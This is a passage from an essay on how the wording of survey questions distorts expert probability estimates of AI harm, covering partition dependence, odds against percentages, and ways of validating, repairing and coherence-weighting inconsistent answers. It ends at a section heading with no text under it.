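In the conjunction fallacy, people give two things together a higher probability than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper, which also reported the dice and flood experiments, is best known for Linda, a fictional woman described as outspoken and concerned about social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

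In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman greatly reduced errors by asking for counts instead of percentages. When they asked what percentage of adult men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 participants fell in each group, only 25% did. Imagining 100 men seems to make it easier to see that the second group is part of the first.

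A survey designer could apply this to harm thresholds by asking experts to picture 1,000 ways the next five years might go and say in how many at least 100 people die, then at least 1,000. Nobody appears to have tried this on AI risk. The format would probably matter most for harm levels that are described vividly.

### Bins, thresholds and fixed probabilities

*Eliciting Subjective Probabilities in Internet Surveys* (Delavande and Rohwedder, 2008) compared two ways of asking ordinary Americans for a whole probability distribution over their future Social Security benefits. In one format, people placed 20 balls in seven bins, each standing for a range of benefits. In the other, they gave a percentage chance for each of several thresholds. More people gave usable answers with the balls, partly because 20 balls always add up to 100%, whereas threshold answers can contradict each other.

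*Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations with Visual Aids in Developing Countries* (Delavande, Giné and McKenzie, 2011) later tested the method in India with beans instead of balls, varying the number of beans, the order of the questions and whether the researcher or the respondent set the range. Answers changed little, though more beans and more intervals made them somewhat more accurate. That is encouraging for the format, but both experiments were about people's own lives, which they know better than anyone knows AI catastrophes, and partition dependence weakens with knowledge.

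Allocating balls also limits experts to a coarse scale. With 20 balls, each represents 5%, so an expert who thinks catastrophe has a 1% chance must answer either 0% or 5%. Using 100 points reduces the step to 1%, which is still far too large to record the 0.08% that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress.

Threshold questions have an advantage over bins because the pull towards equal shares partly cancels out. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief, and uses a property of the model to look for a way to avoid partition dependence. In a yes-or-no question, the prior adds the same amount to every answer, so subtracting one answer from another removes it.

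An expert might believe that the chances of at least minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm are 80, 50, 20 and 5%. If each of her answers gives 25% weight to a 50/50 split, she states 72.5, 50, 27.5 and 16.25%. Subtracting each answer from the one before gives 22.5, 22.5 and 11.25% for exactly minor, substantial and severe harm. These are three quarters of the 30, 30 and 15% she believes, so they are in the right proportions to one another.

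Subtraction doesn't help with catastrophe because there is no higher threshold to subtract, so her 16.25% still includes 12.5 points that have nothing to do with her beliefs. Adding a threshold at 100 million deaths would only move the problem to the new top level. The model must fail somewhere near zero, since people would surely give 0%, not 12.5%, to a death toll larger than the world's population. AI catastrophe is close enough to that end of the scale that the correction is least reliable for the estimate officials most need corrected.

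The fixed-probability format has no categories, so respondents can't be drawn towards giving each one an equal share. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, directly compared this format with asking for probabilities for bins. Participants took five surveys. They answered the same two sets of questions in the first and last surveys, with the formats swapped, and three other sets in between. Because the same people answered the same questions in both formats, a difference between formats could not come from a difference between groups of people.

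Fixed-probability answers are harder to average because they have no upper limit. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which AI researchers and members of the public predicted what each group believed about when AI systems would have subjective experience. In the fixed-probability version, the 377 members of the public who predicted the public's beliefs gave a median year of 2050, but a few very distant years raised the mean to 2118. In the fixed-date version, the answers were percentages, which can't exceed 100, and the median and mean were 40% and 43.9%. Answers in deaths would be even more lopsided than answers in years, since one expert might say 200 and another 200 million.

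### How question form moved AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the best evidence on AI specialists, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The organisers assigned question forms at random, so the groups should differ only by chance. One comparison concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the researchers gave the probability of reaching it within fixed numbers of years (usually 10, 20 and 50), and the other half gave the number of years until the probability would be 10, 50 and 90%. Each person saw only one form throughout, to keep the survey simple.

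The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curves gave machines an even chance of reaching this level within 17 years in the fixed-probability group and within 34 years in the fixed-years group. Both question forms elicit points on the same curve, so people answering consistently would have produced roughly the same date. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. That shift is probably still real, because both surveys combined the same two forms, and even the fixed-years group's 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years forecast in 2022.

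Grace and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had already found effects of this kind in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. They noted that earlier forecasting research gave no clear guidance on which form is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also used both forms in a 2019 survey, but the fixed periods for AI milestones were much shorter, at one, five and ten years.

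Respondents gave lower probabilities when a question named a date and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a date. If the same held for harm, asking how likely AI is to kill 1,000 people would produce lower risk estimates than asking how many deaths AI has a 5% chance of causing. But the effect may not carry over from dates to death tolls, and researchers would have to run that comparison to find out.

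The survey also found a gap of about 70 years between forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same achievement. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. If occupations consist of tasks, the second should come no later than the first. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases may have made full automation seem further off, in which case unpacking lowered the probability instead of raising it. The organisers suggest other possible explanations, including that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science.

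The most useful comparison for harm is between different questions about the worst outcomes. Nearly all respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (with "human extinction" as the example). Each person then answered one of three direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

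| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The time limit lowered the mean, as it should, but the narrower loss-of-control version got higher answers. The first two rows are also odd, because the five-way question should have the higher mean, yet its mean is little more than half the other. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are presumably extremely bad outcomes, and the five-way question told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which most would think makes disaster more likely.

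Partition dependence predicts this pattern, because five outcomes pull answers towards 20% and a yes-or-no question pulls them towards 50%. In the weighted-average model, a weight of 24% on equal shares and a real mean belief of 5.5% would produce both means. This is weak evidence for the model, because a model with two adjustable numbers can fit most pairs of figures. However, anyone who put a 24% weight on an even split would answer at least 12% to a yes-or-no question, and half the respondents answered 5% or less. If partition dependence is responsible, it must act mainly on a minority, perhaps people with no settled view who write 50%.

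Other differences between the questions could also affect the answers. Some people may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than extremely bad, and the direct questions came at the end of the survey, after questions about other dangers. Randomly assigning people to a five-way or a yes-or-no question, with identical definitions, would show whether the format itself changes the answers.

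The five-way question has been asked over a longer period than any other ordered AI question described here. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 2% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which had 524 respondents. The mean was less stable, falling from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The medians are far below 20%, so most researchers don't divide their probability evenly among the five outcomes. In 2023, 36% of respondents gave no probability to at least one of the two extremes.

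AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the head of the group that runs the survey, says another wave took place in 2024. The results from that wave were still described as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Percentages against odds

Question form had its largest effect on very small probabilities. As part of its work on the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5% and extinction caused by AI a median of 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then estimated each risk by filling in X in a "1-in-X" chance.

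The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, 750,000 times lower than before, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower. No plausible change of opinion about AI could explain drops this large, so at least one of the two sets of answers must be a very poor measure of what people believed.

The experiment changed both the unit and the examples. A list of examples that ends with the chances of being struck by lightning and becoming president prompts people to place extinction somewhere among them, and the median answers were slightly below the chance of becoming president. An empty percentage box also influences answers, because the percentages people see in daily life are mostly between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 2% in the box and 1 in 10 million on the other form, and mean the same thing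 by both. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested repeating the study with the examples as percentages, and with odds next to common events such as rolling a five on a die. Those versions would show how much of the drop each change caused.

Research on risk communication offers a possible explanation for this result. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) describes a series of experiments, most with about 125 participants, on why people perceive a probability as higher when it is written as "1 in X". People found these ratios easier to picture and thought of examples more easily. If 1 in 1,000 feels larger than 0.1%, someone who wants to express "tiny" has to choose a much bigger X, so the format could make respondents understate a risk even though it makes readers overestimate it.

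Asking for odds can also reverse the order of answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. An expert who gave severe harm or worse 1 in 700 and catastrophe 1 in 500 would break the monotonicity constraint, but she may only have thought that the larger number meant a higher chance. The paper suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, as long as the denominators match. A survey could therefore ask for chances in a million at every threshold and show the equivalent percentage beside each answer.

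Analysts also need to convert "1 in X" answers into probabilities before averaging them. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a million, the mean probability is about 5%. Averaging the two values of X instead gives about 500,000, or a risk of 0.0002%.

AI Impacts doubts that this effect undermines its own survey. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many others gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant minuscule chances. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, although they had presumably come across other rare dangers. As far as AI Impacts knows, researchers have observed the extreme drop only once.

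These are good reasons to think that the median of 5% didn't come from researchers rounding up probabilities as small as 0.0001%. They don't show that the same researchers would still say 5% after reading the ten examples, because an anchor can move a sincere answer as easily as a careless one. The next survey could test this with very little extra effort by showing the examples to a random half of its respondents.

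### From students to experts

Experiments on students can show that an effect exists and which change of wording produces it. They are a poor guide to its size among experts, who may know more, care more or already have settled views.

Professional knowledge reduces partition dependence somewhat but apparently does little to prevent the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 103 internists about the symptoms of patients with particular illnesses. On average, 91% of them ranked a pair of symptoms as more probable than the less likely of the two alone. Their medical knowledge may have contributed to the error, since adding a typical symptom to an unusual one makes the pair look more like the illness. AI specialists could make the same error about a scenario that resembles the disasters they study.

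The survey of AI researchers shows that technical training doesn't remove the effects of wording, either. Most of its respondents work with probabilities every day, yet they gave dates twice as far in the future with one form of the question as with the other. These effects, measured in years and percentage points, are much smaller than a factor of several hundred thousand.

No published test has compared odds with percentages among AI experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect on the public had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views on the topics and superforecasters are more fluent with probability. Superforecasters can use tiny numbers when answering in percentages, and their forecast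 for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%.

A critic replied that "smaller" could cover a wide range of effects. A 1,000-fold drop, still far smaller than the one among the graduates, would take the AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 3% to 0.003%. If odds and reference events only halved the estimate, to 1.5%, the case for taking the risk seriously would be almost as strong.

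## What survey designers do with inconsistent answers

Suppose an expert gives a 40% probability to minor harm or worse from AI, 10% to substantial harm or worse, 15% to severe harm or worse and 2% to catastrophe. The second and third answers are inconsistent, because all severe harm counts as substantial harm or worse and so cannot be more probable. The survey designer can choose a format that prevents such answers, or have the software reject them or ask her to check them. Otherwise, an analyst has to decide how to handle them.

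### Formats that prevent a reversal

The 100-point allocation, the conditional chain and linked sliders all make it impossible to give worse harm a higher exceedance probability than milder harm. With linked sliders, each level of harm has its own slider, and the software adjusts the others whenever the expert moves one. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023), reanalysed an experiment that used a simple version. Participants estimated how common two species of turtle were on an imaginary island, and when someone set one species to 20%, the screen showed the other at 80%.

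With five levels of harm, the software has to choose which sliders to move when an expert changes one. Suppose an expert has set 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5%, from negligible harm to catastrophe. She then raises severe harm from 15% to 32%, and the software shrinks the other four in proportion to keep the total at 100%. Catastrophe drops from 5% to 4%, even though she has become more worried and didn't move that slider.

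These formats can also hide misunderstandings. In the survey of 272 experts, anyone who read the question literally would have had to reduce their answers to fit the 100-point limit. If the form had accepted a total of 330, the researchers would have seen that something was wrong.

A conditional chain can hide a similar mistake. Suppose an expert's exceedance probabilities are 80, 50, 20 and 5%, and she overlooks the words "if it has reached the previous level" and enters those four numbers as her conditional probabilities. Their product puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.4%, less than a tenth of the 5% she believes, and nobody would suspect an error from that figure alone.

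### Refusing an answer

Hard validation means the software won't accept an inconsistent entry. When the questions run from mild harm to catastrophe, the software caps each answer at the one before. The expert who typed 10% and then 15% gets a message that the second number can't be higher than 10%. She could go back and raise the 10%, but it's easier to change the 15% and move on, so the survey records 40%, 10%, 10% and 2%.

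The first answer therefore sets the maximum for all the others. Someone who rushes the first question and enters 5% for minor harm or worse can't later enter 10% for severe harm or worse unless she goes back and raises the first number. If each question has its own page and there is no back button, she can't correct that number even if she no longer believes it.

If a survey starts with catastrophe, each entry sets a minimum for the next. The same expert would enter 2% for catastrophe, then 15% for severe harm or worse, and the software would reject her 10% for substantial harm or worse because it is below 15%. The easiest fix is to raise the 10% to 15%. Her chance of severe harm or worse then stays at 15%, whereas the opposite order would have made it 10%. Hard validation probably lowers estimates when a survey starts with mild harm and raises them when it starts with catastrophe. A designer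 could measure the effect by giving each order to a random half of the experts, but no AI survey seems to have published such a test.

### Asking the expert to look again

Soft validation means pointing out the conflict and letting the respondent decide what to do. An early example is a 1993 US telephone survey described in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations* (Dominitz and Manski 1994, published in a journal in 1997). Interviewers asked people for the percent chance that their household income over the next 12 months would be less than each of four amounts, in rising order. The chance should never fall as the amount rises, so if an answer was lower than the one before it, the interviewer told the respondent.

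Dominitz and Manski write that this method ensured coherent answers every time, so their interviewers can't have let many conflicts stand, and the method was a little firmer than pure soft validation. They don't report how many people needed the reminder or which conflicting answer they changed, and both facts would help anyone designing a survey about AI.

Before the threshold questions, the interviewers asked for the lowest and highest income the household could possibly have. The computer used the midpoint to pick four consecutive amounts from a list that ran from $5,000 to $150,000. This was partly to avoid anchoring. A person who expects at least $30,000 but first hears a question about $15,000 may start to think $15,000 is reasonable and give it too high a probability. An AI survey could copy this by first asking for the lowest and highest plausible death toll, though for many risks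 the answers would be zero and the entire population.

Interviewers also skipped the remaining questions once someone answered 100%, since an income that is certain to be under $20,000 is certain to be under $25,000. The equivalent in an AI survey would be to fill in 0% for the more severe levels after an expert gives 0% to minor harm or worse. This saves time, but one mistaken 0% would then determine all four answers.

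Checking the order of the answers misses people who give the same answer every time. Of the 489 people who answered the threshold questions, 52 gave the same probability for all four amounts. Of these, 22 answered 100%, 15 answered 0%, and 15 repeated a number in between. Equal answers don't break the monotonicity constraint, so they didn't call for a reminder. In an AI survey, answering 50% for all four thresholds would mean a 50% chance of catastrophe, a 50% chance of negligible harm, and no chance of anything in between, which few people who give that answer can mean.

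Dominitz and Manski's best evidence that the final answers were meaningful is that they tracked people's actual incomes. An extra $1,000 of income over the past year went with an extra $896 in the median income people expected. That is reassuring about the method, but people know their own income, and there is no past rate of AI catastrophes to compare an expert's answer with.

### Repairing answers after the survey

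If the survey has no checks, an analyst may receive inconsistent answers such as 40, 10, 15 and 2%. The simplest response is to drop the expert, which is fine if people who make mistakes are otherwise like everyone else, but they may not be. In the income survey, excluding refusals and unusable answers left 437 of 622 people, including 77% of those with a college degree and 44% of those who hadn't finished high school.

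An analyst can also sort the answers from highest to lowest, which gives 40, 15, 10 and 2%. This assumes that the expert meant all four numbers but attached two of them to the wrong questions.

The standard repair is isotonic regression, which finds the non-rising sequence closest to the original answers. "Closest" means that the sum of the squared changes is as small as possible. The usual way to calculate it is to pool adjacent violators, and it can be done by hand:

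1. Start with the mildest threshold and compare each answer with the one before. The 10 is below the 40, so both stay.
2. The 15 is above the 10, so replace both with their average, 12.5.
3. Check that the average is no higher than the answer before it. It is below 40, so it stays.
4. Move on to the 2, which is below 12.5. The result is 40, 12.5, 12.5 and 2%.

Sometimes the analyst has to add another answer to a pooled pair. If the expert had given catastrophe 14% instead of 2%, that would have been above the pair's average of 12.5%, so the analyst would average all three original answers, and the full set would become 40%, 13%, 13% and 13%.

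Collins and colleagues use a more general version, which finds the closest coherent set for any group of related probabilities and measures how far the answers had to move. Answers of 10% and 15% each move 2.5 points, so the distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. One reason to prefer the closest set, given in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, is that people are often incoherent without knowing it and might want to change their answers as little as possible once told.

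The table shows what each treatment does to the same four answers. The last row shows what she meant if she misunderstood the questions, as explained below.

| Treatment | Minor or worse | Substantial or worse | Severe or worse | Catastrophe | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 15% | 2% | 1.67 |
| Cap, mildest question first | 40% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 1.62 |
| Floor, worst question first | 40% | 15% | 15% | 2% | 1.72 |
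| Sorting | 40% | 15% | 10% | 2% | 1.67 |
| Pooling | 40% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2% | 1.67 |
| Correcting a misreading | 67% | 27% | 17% | 2% | 2.13 |

Pooling has the best guarantee, since pooled answers score better than the originals under squared error whatever happens. Sorting leaves the score unchanged if harm stays below substantial or reaches severe. But if harm is substantial and not severe, sorting improves the score by 0.10 and pooling by only 0.05.

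The drawback of pooling is that it gives neighbouring "this level or worse" questions the same probability. If substantial harm or worse and severe harm or worse both have a 12.5% chance, then harm that is substantial but not severe has no chance at all. The expert never said that, and she probably doesn't believe that AI could cause no injuries or hundreds of deaths but not ten deaths. Caps and floors also produce this zero. Sorting gives substantial but not severe harm a 5% chance, which is at least possible.

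Averaging also works badly for tiny probabilities. Suppose an expert gives severe harm or worse 0.01% and means to give catastrophe 0.001%, but types 1% by accident. Averaging gives 0.505% for both, which is about 50 times her answer for severe harm and 500 times what she meant for catastrophe. An analyst could average the logarithms instead, which gives 0.1% for both, but this loses the guarantee, because the repaired answers would score slightly worse than the originals if the catastrophe happened.

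Analysts can also smooth the answers by fitting a curve to them. Dominitz and Manski did this for all 437 people, using the log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail that often suits incomes. A cumulative curve never falls, so fitting one would remove any reversal, but it can also remove real doubt. One person gave chances of 0, 0, 80 and 100% of earning less than four increasing amounts. The fitted curve put all the probability on exactly the third amount, so it gave no chance of earning less than that, though she had put the chance at 80%. The best-fitting curve shrank to a single income for 85 of the 437 people.

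This problem would be common in AI surveys, because many experts are certain about the mild levels of harm. For example, an expert might give 100% to minor harm or worse, 100% to substantial harm or worse, 20% to severe harm or worse and 0% to catastrophe. These answers have the same problem because only one of them is between 0% and 100%.

### When the expert has misread the question

All these repairs assume that the expert understood the questions and got a number slightly wrong. She may instead have missed the words "or worse" and entered the probability of each level alone, with 40% for minor harm, 10% for substantial harm, 15% for severe harm and 2% for catastrophe. Those beliefs are coherent, because they add up to 67% and leave 33% for negligible harm.

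The exceedance probabilities she should have entered are running totals from the worst level up:

- Catastrophe: 2%
- Severe or worse: 15 + 2 = 17%
- Substantial or worse: 10 + 15 + 2 = 27%
- Minor or worse: 40 + 10 + 15 + 2 = 67%

Pooling gave 40, 12.5, 12.5 and 2%. It changed the two numbers that conflicted and left the 40% unchanged, although that was the answer furthest from what she meant. The caps, floors, sorting and pooling all give a mean severity score between 1.62 and 1.72, while the misreading explanation gives 2.13. The pooled score is 0.46 below the right one, a gap about as large as the 0.44 by which pragmatic mitigations lowered the score of the median risk in the 272-expert survey. Finding out what she meant therefore matters much more than deciding which repair to use.

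The main reason to ask experts about inconsistent answers, rather than repair them, is that an expert can say in a few seconds what she meant, while an analyst who has only the numbers can't find out. If the message says only that each number must be no higher than the one before, an expert who has misread the questions will lower the number that is too high and move further from her real view. A better message would repeat her answers in words, for example: "You gave a 10% chance to substantial harm or worse and a 15% chance to severe harm or worse. Severe harm is included in the first of these." She can then see that she has answered a different question and re-enter all four numbers.

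Validation catches a misreading only when it produces a reversal. If the expert had entered 40, 10, 5 and 2%, the answers would pass every check, hard or soft. They could be her real exceedance probabilities, or they could be category probabilities, in which case the correct exceedance probabilities are 57, 17, 7 and 2%. The expert from earlier, with 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5% on the five levels, would also pass the checks, because 30, 30, 15 and 5% never rise. Her mean severity would be calculated as 1.80 instead of 2.55.

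The software can detect a misreading only when the expert thinks a worse level of harm is more likely than a milder one, so it flags pessimists more often than optimists. If the analyst then drops everyone whose answers contain a reversal, the panel loses some of its most worried members because of how a question was worded.

Designers could catch far more of these misreadings by also asking for the probability of negligible harm or worse. Surveys normally leave this question out because the answer is always 100%. An expert who understood the questions would enter 100%, but the expert who misread them would enter 33%, and her five answers would add up to exactly 100%. Correct exceedance answers add up to more than 100% unless the expert is sure that harm will be negligible, because the first answer alone is 100%. The extra question would also catch a misreading behind answers of 40, 10, 5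 and 2%, which look fine on their own, because the expert would enter 43% first. Experts may find the question odd. A designer could show the first row already filled in, which might prevent the misreading but would lose the test.

### What the AI surveys document

Saeri and colleagues report that participants distributed 100 percentage points across the five levels, and that they ran all three rounds in Qualtrics. They explain the five-year horizon, the severity thresholds, the choice of actors and sectors, and the rule for declaring consensus, but they don't mention an error message or say what happened when someone's points added up to 95 or 105. Survey software like this can refuse to continue until the total is right, and it may have done so here. In later rounds, the researchers filled in each person's earlier answers to save effort, so an expert who had misread the severity question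 in September would have found her mistaken numbers already entered in October.

The 2023 survey of AI conference authors avoided reversals about extinction by asking each person only one of its three direct questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its 2022 tournament results gives no rule for handling reversed answers. Such answers may not show up in the medians from the tournament or from the institute's newer panel.

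None of these projects has published a count of experts whose answers broke the rule. Such a count would be easy to make where the questions allow reversals, as in the tournament, because the organisers already have the data.

### How often people contradict themselves, and whether a second look helps

Without counts of violations, we can only guess how common they are among AI experts. In Tversky and Kahneman's studies of other subjects, the rate ranged from zero among 96 students who ranked running times to 85% on the question about Linda the bank teller. Questions that list death counts on a single page probably produce few violations, as the running times did, while ten-column descriptions of harm on separate pages could produce many more.

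*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become more consistent after thinking a question through in parts. Ninety-six people made forecasts in a laboratory in April 2019 about whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Their payment depended partly on how the forecasts turned out, so they had a reason to be careful.

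For each decision, participants estimated the chance that the person would go ahead. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which that person would act and the actual chance of success, and answered the original question again. If someone thinks that May would call an election with at least a 60% chance of winning, and that her chance is 80%, they should think an election is more likely than not. Gomez and colleagues counted a first answer as inconsistent if it was on the opposite side of 50% from what the two later estimates implied.

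By that standard, 86 of the 288 judgments (29.9%) were inconsistent, and nearly 64% of the participants made at least one inconsistent judgment. Reconsidering barely reduced the total, from 86 to 82. At the second attempt, 11 of the inconsistent judgments (12.8%) became consistent, while 7 of the consistent ones (3.5%) became inconsistent.

These figures are discouraging, but they provide little evidence about soft validation, because nobody told the participants that their answers conflicted. The experiment tested whether people notice by themselves. The inconsistencies were also less clear-cut than a reversal between nested thresholds. Participants who were unsure what May was thinking could reasonably give an election a 40% chance even though their own best guesses implied that she would call one. The experiment does suggest that letting experts review their answers, without showing them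 where the conflict is, will fix few mistakes.

Training people in a careful procedure may not help much either. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a structured way to weigh evidence that intelligence agencies recommend, with untrained colleagues from the same intake. The untrained group was slightly more accurate and slightly more coherent. The researchers improved accuracy far more by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Some of that gain must come from the averaging, which would have helped even if every analyst had been coherent.

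### Do coherent people forecast better?

If inconsistent answers are a sign of carelessness or ignorance, an analyst could keep everyone in the panel but give less weight to people who contradict themselves. This method, called coherence weighting, needs only two or more logically connected questions. It is attractive for AI catastrophes because it doesn't require a record of past forecasts, which nobody has for such events.

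In the most common version, a person's weight shrinks exponentially with the distance between her answers and the closest coherent set. The formula is e^(−βι), where ι (the Greek letter iota) is that distance and a larger β means a larger penalty. The expert who said 10% and 15% has a distance of about 0.035 when her probabilities are written as fractions. She keeps 97% of the weight of a fully coherent expert if β is 1, 70% if β is 10, and 3% if β is 100.

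Early studies found no steady link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues think that these studies had too few participants to detect one, and that their two measures didn't match, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the coherence score but added up in the accuracy score. Later work has mostly been favourable:

- *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, which Predd and three co-authors published in 2008, introduced a way to combine forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions. It gave more accurate group forecasts than rival methods on real-world data, which Collins and colleagues describe as forecasts about sport and the economy.
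- *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) applied weights to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people, and also improved accuracy.
- Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked for extra, logically related judgments, then used them both to adjust each person's answers and to set the weights. The result was up to 30% better than a simple average.

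The data that Karvetski and colleagues used show why the method works. They asked 58 psychology students to judge the probability of four statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, students gave probabilities that the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong, was not Armstrong, was Buzz Aldrin, and was either Armstrong or Aldrin. The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was either of them.

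Thirty of the students saw the statements for a topic about 60 questions apart, and 28 saw them one after another. A student who knows the answer gives 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to either, so she is coherent even if she forgets her earlier answers. A student who is guessing might give 60% to Armstrong, 30% to Aldrin an hour later, and then 70% to either. Coherence is therefore a sign of knowledge when the questions are far apart, but not when they are side by side, because then anyone who can add will be coherent.

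Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data by drawing random groups of students, and the results fit that explanation. When the questions were apart, coherence weighting was more accurate than a simple average in at least 82% of random pairs and in every sampled group of about 11 or more. When the questions were together, it was more accurate in at least 59% of pairs and in every sampled group of about 27 or more. The largest reduction in error was 21.4%. The researchers had already adjusted everyone's answers to be coherent, so these improvements were in addition to any gains from that adjustment.

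They measured accuracy by absolute error, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. For facts that are simply true or false, averaging people's answers doesn't reduce absolute error, so the simple average was an easy baseline to beat. Absolute error also rewards exaggerated confidence, and the harshest weights favoured students who were both coherent and certain. The finding doesn't depend on this choice of measure, since Karvetski and colleagues had used squared error on the same data and still found a large gain.

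The turtle experiments, with 2,858 participants, gave an even bigger reduction, 38.0%. Participants had enough information to calculate the right answer using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Reasoning coherently in that task is more or less the same as being right, so the reduction is weak evidence about forecasting.

People can give coherent answers by accident. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which satisfied the constraints and earned them full weight, though their average error was about 25 percentage points. In one condition, with the harshest weights, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 because they were more likely to include one of these participants.

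Coherence picked out knowledgeable students because some of them remembered the moon landing, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030. An expert who gives 20% on one page and a matching 20% on another may only be remembering her earlier answer. Experts who give catastrophe 90% and 0.1% can both be coherent and would then get equal weight, so the method can't help with the largest disagreements in the field. If reversals came mostly from misreading, it would also reduce the weight of the wrong people. With β at 100, the expert who entered 40, 10, 15 and 2% would have almost no weight, while one who misread the questions in the same way but entered 40, 10, 5 and 2% would keep her full weight.

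Survey designers can instead measure coherence on other questions. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire for this, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. An AI survey could put a few such questions at the start, but the benefit may be small. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics instead of the one in question, the improvement was small, and it almost disappeared when the questions were side by side.

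### Enforcing consistency or recording inconsistency

The case for having survey software enforce consistency is practical. Nobody is available to phone 272 experts about inconsistent answers, and answers that imply a −5% chance of substantial harm can't go on a risk curve. If an analyst repairs the answers afterwards, the dataset contains numbers the experts never gave, whereas software that makes experts fix the conflict at least records their own numbers. Enforcement is also fair to experts in one respect, since most people who understand the conflict would want to correct it.

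Collins and colleagues argue instead that where coherence is a sign of knowledge, researchers may do better to let differences in incoherence "flourish" by spacing related questions apart, then repair and weight the answers. They acknowledge that this sounds perverse. It would also exhaust experts in a survey on AI risk. The 272 experts claimed expertise in about eight risks each on average, so with two scenarios and four thresholds, the average expert would face nearly 70 separate questions in scattered order, on top of the rest of the survey.

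A better reason to record inconsistency is that it shows researchers which of their questions are faulty. If 2 of 272 experts gave reversed answers, the designer could pool them and do nothing more. If 60 did, and most of them were answering about power centralisation, something in the wording of that page needs fixing, and the same fault has probably affected experts whose answers look fine. With hard validation, the designer couldn't tell these situations apart, because the data would contain no reversed answers in either case.

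Soft validation can keep most of the benefits of each approach if the software saves both the first and final answers. The expert sees her conflicting answers stated in words, then either changes whichever she likes or leaves them and writes a line about why. The researchers can then publish how many people saw the message, how many changed an answer, and whether they lowered the higher number or raised the lower one. If nearly everybody lowers the second number, that would suggest that people are obeying the message rather than thinking again.

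An expert who sees the message once also learns the rule and will watch for the conflict on every later page, so her remaining answers are weaker evidence of how well she understood the questions. A designer who wants an accurate count of reversals should therefore hold the messages back until the expert has finished the severity questions, then show her the conflicts together.

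## What the Delphi method adds

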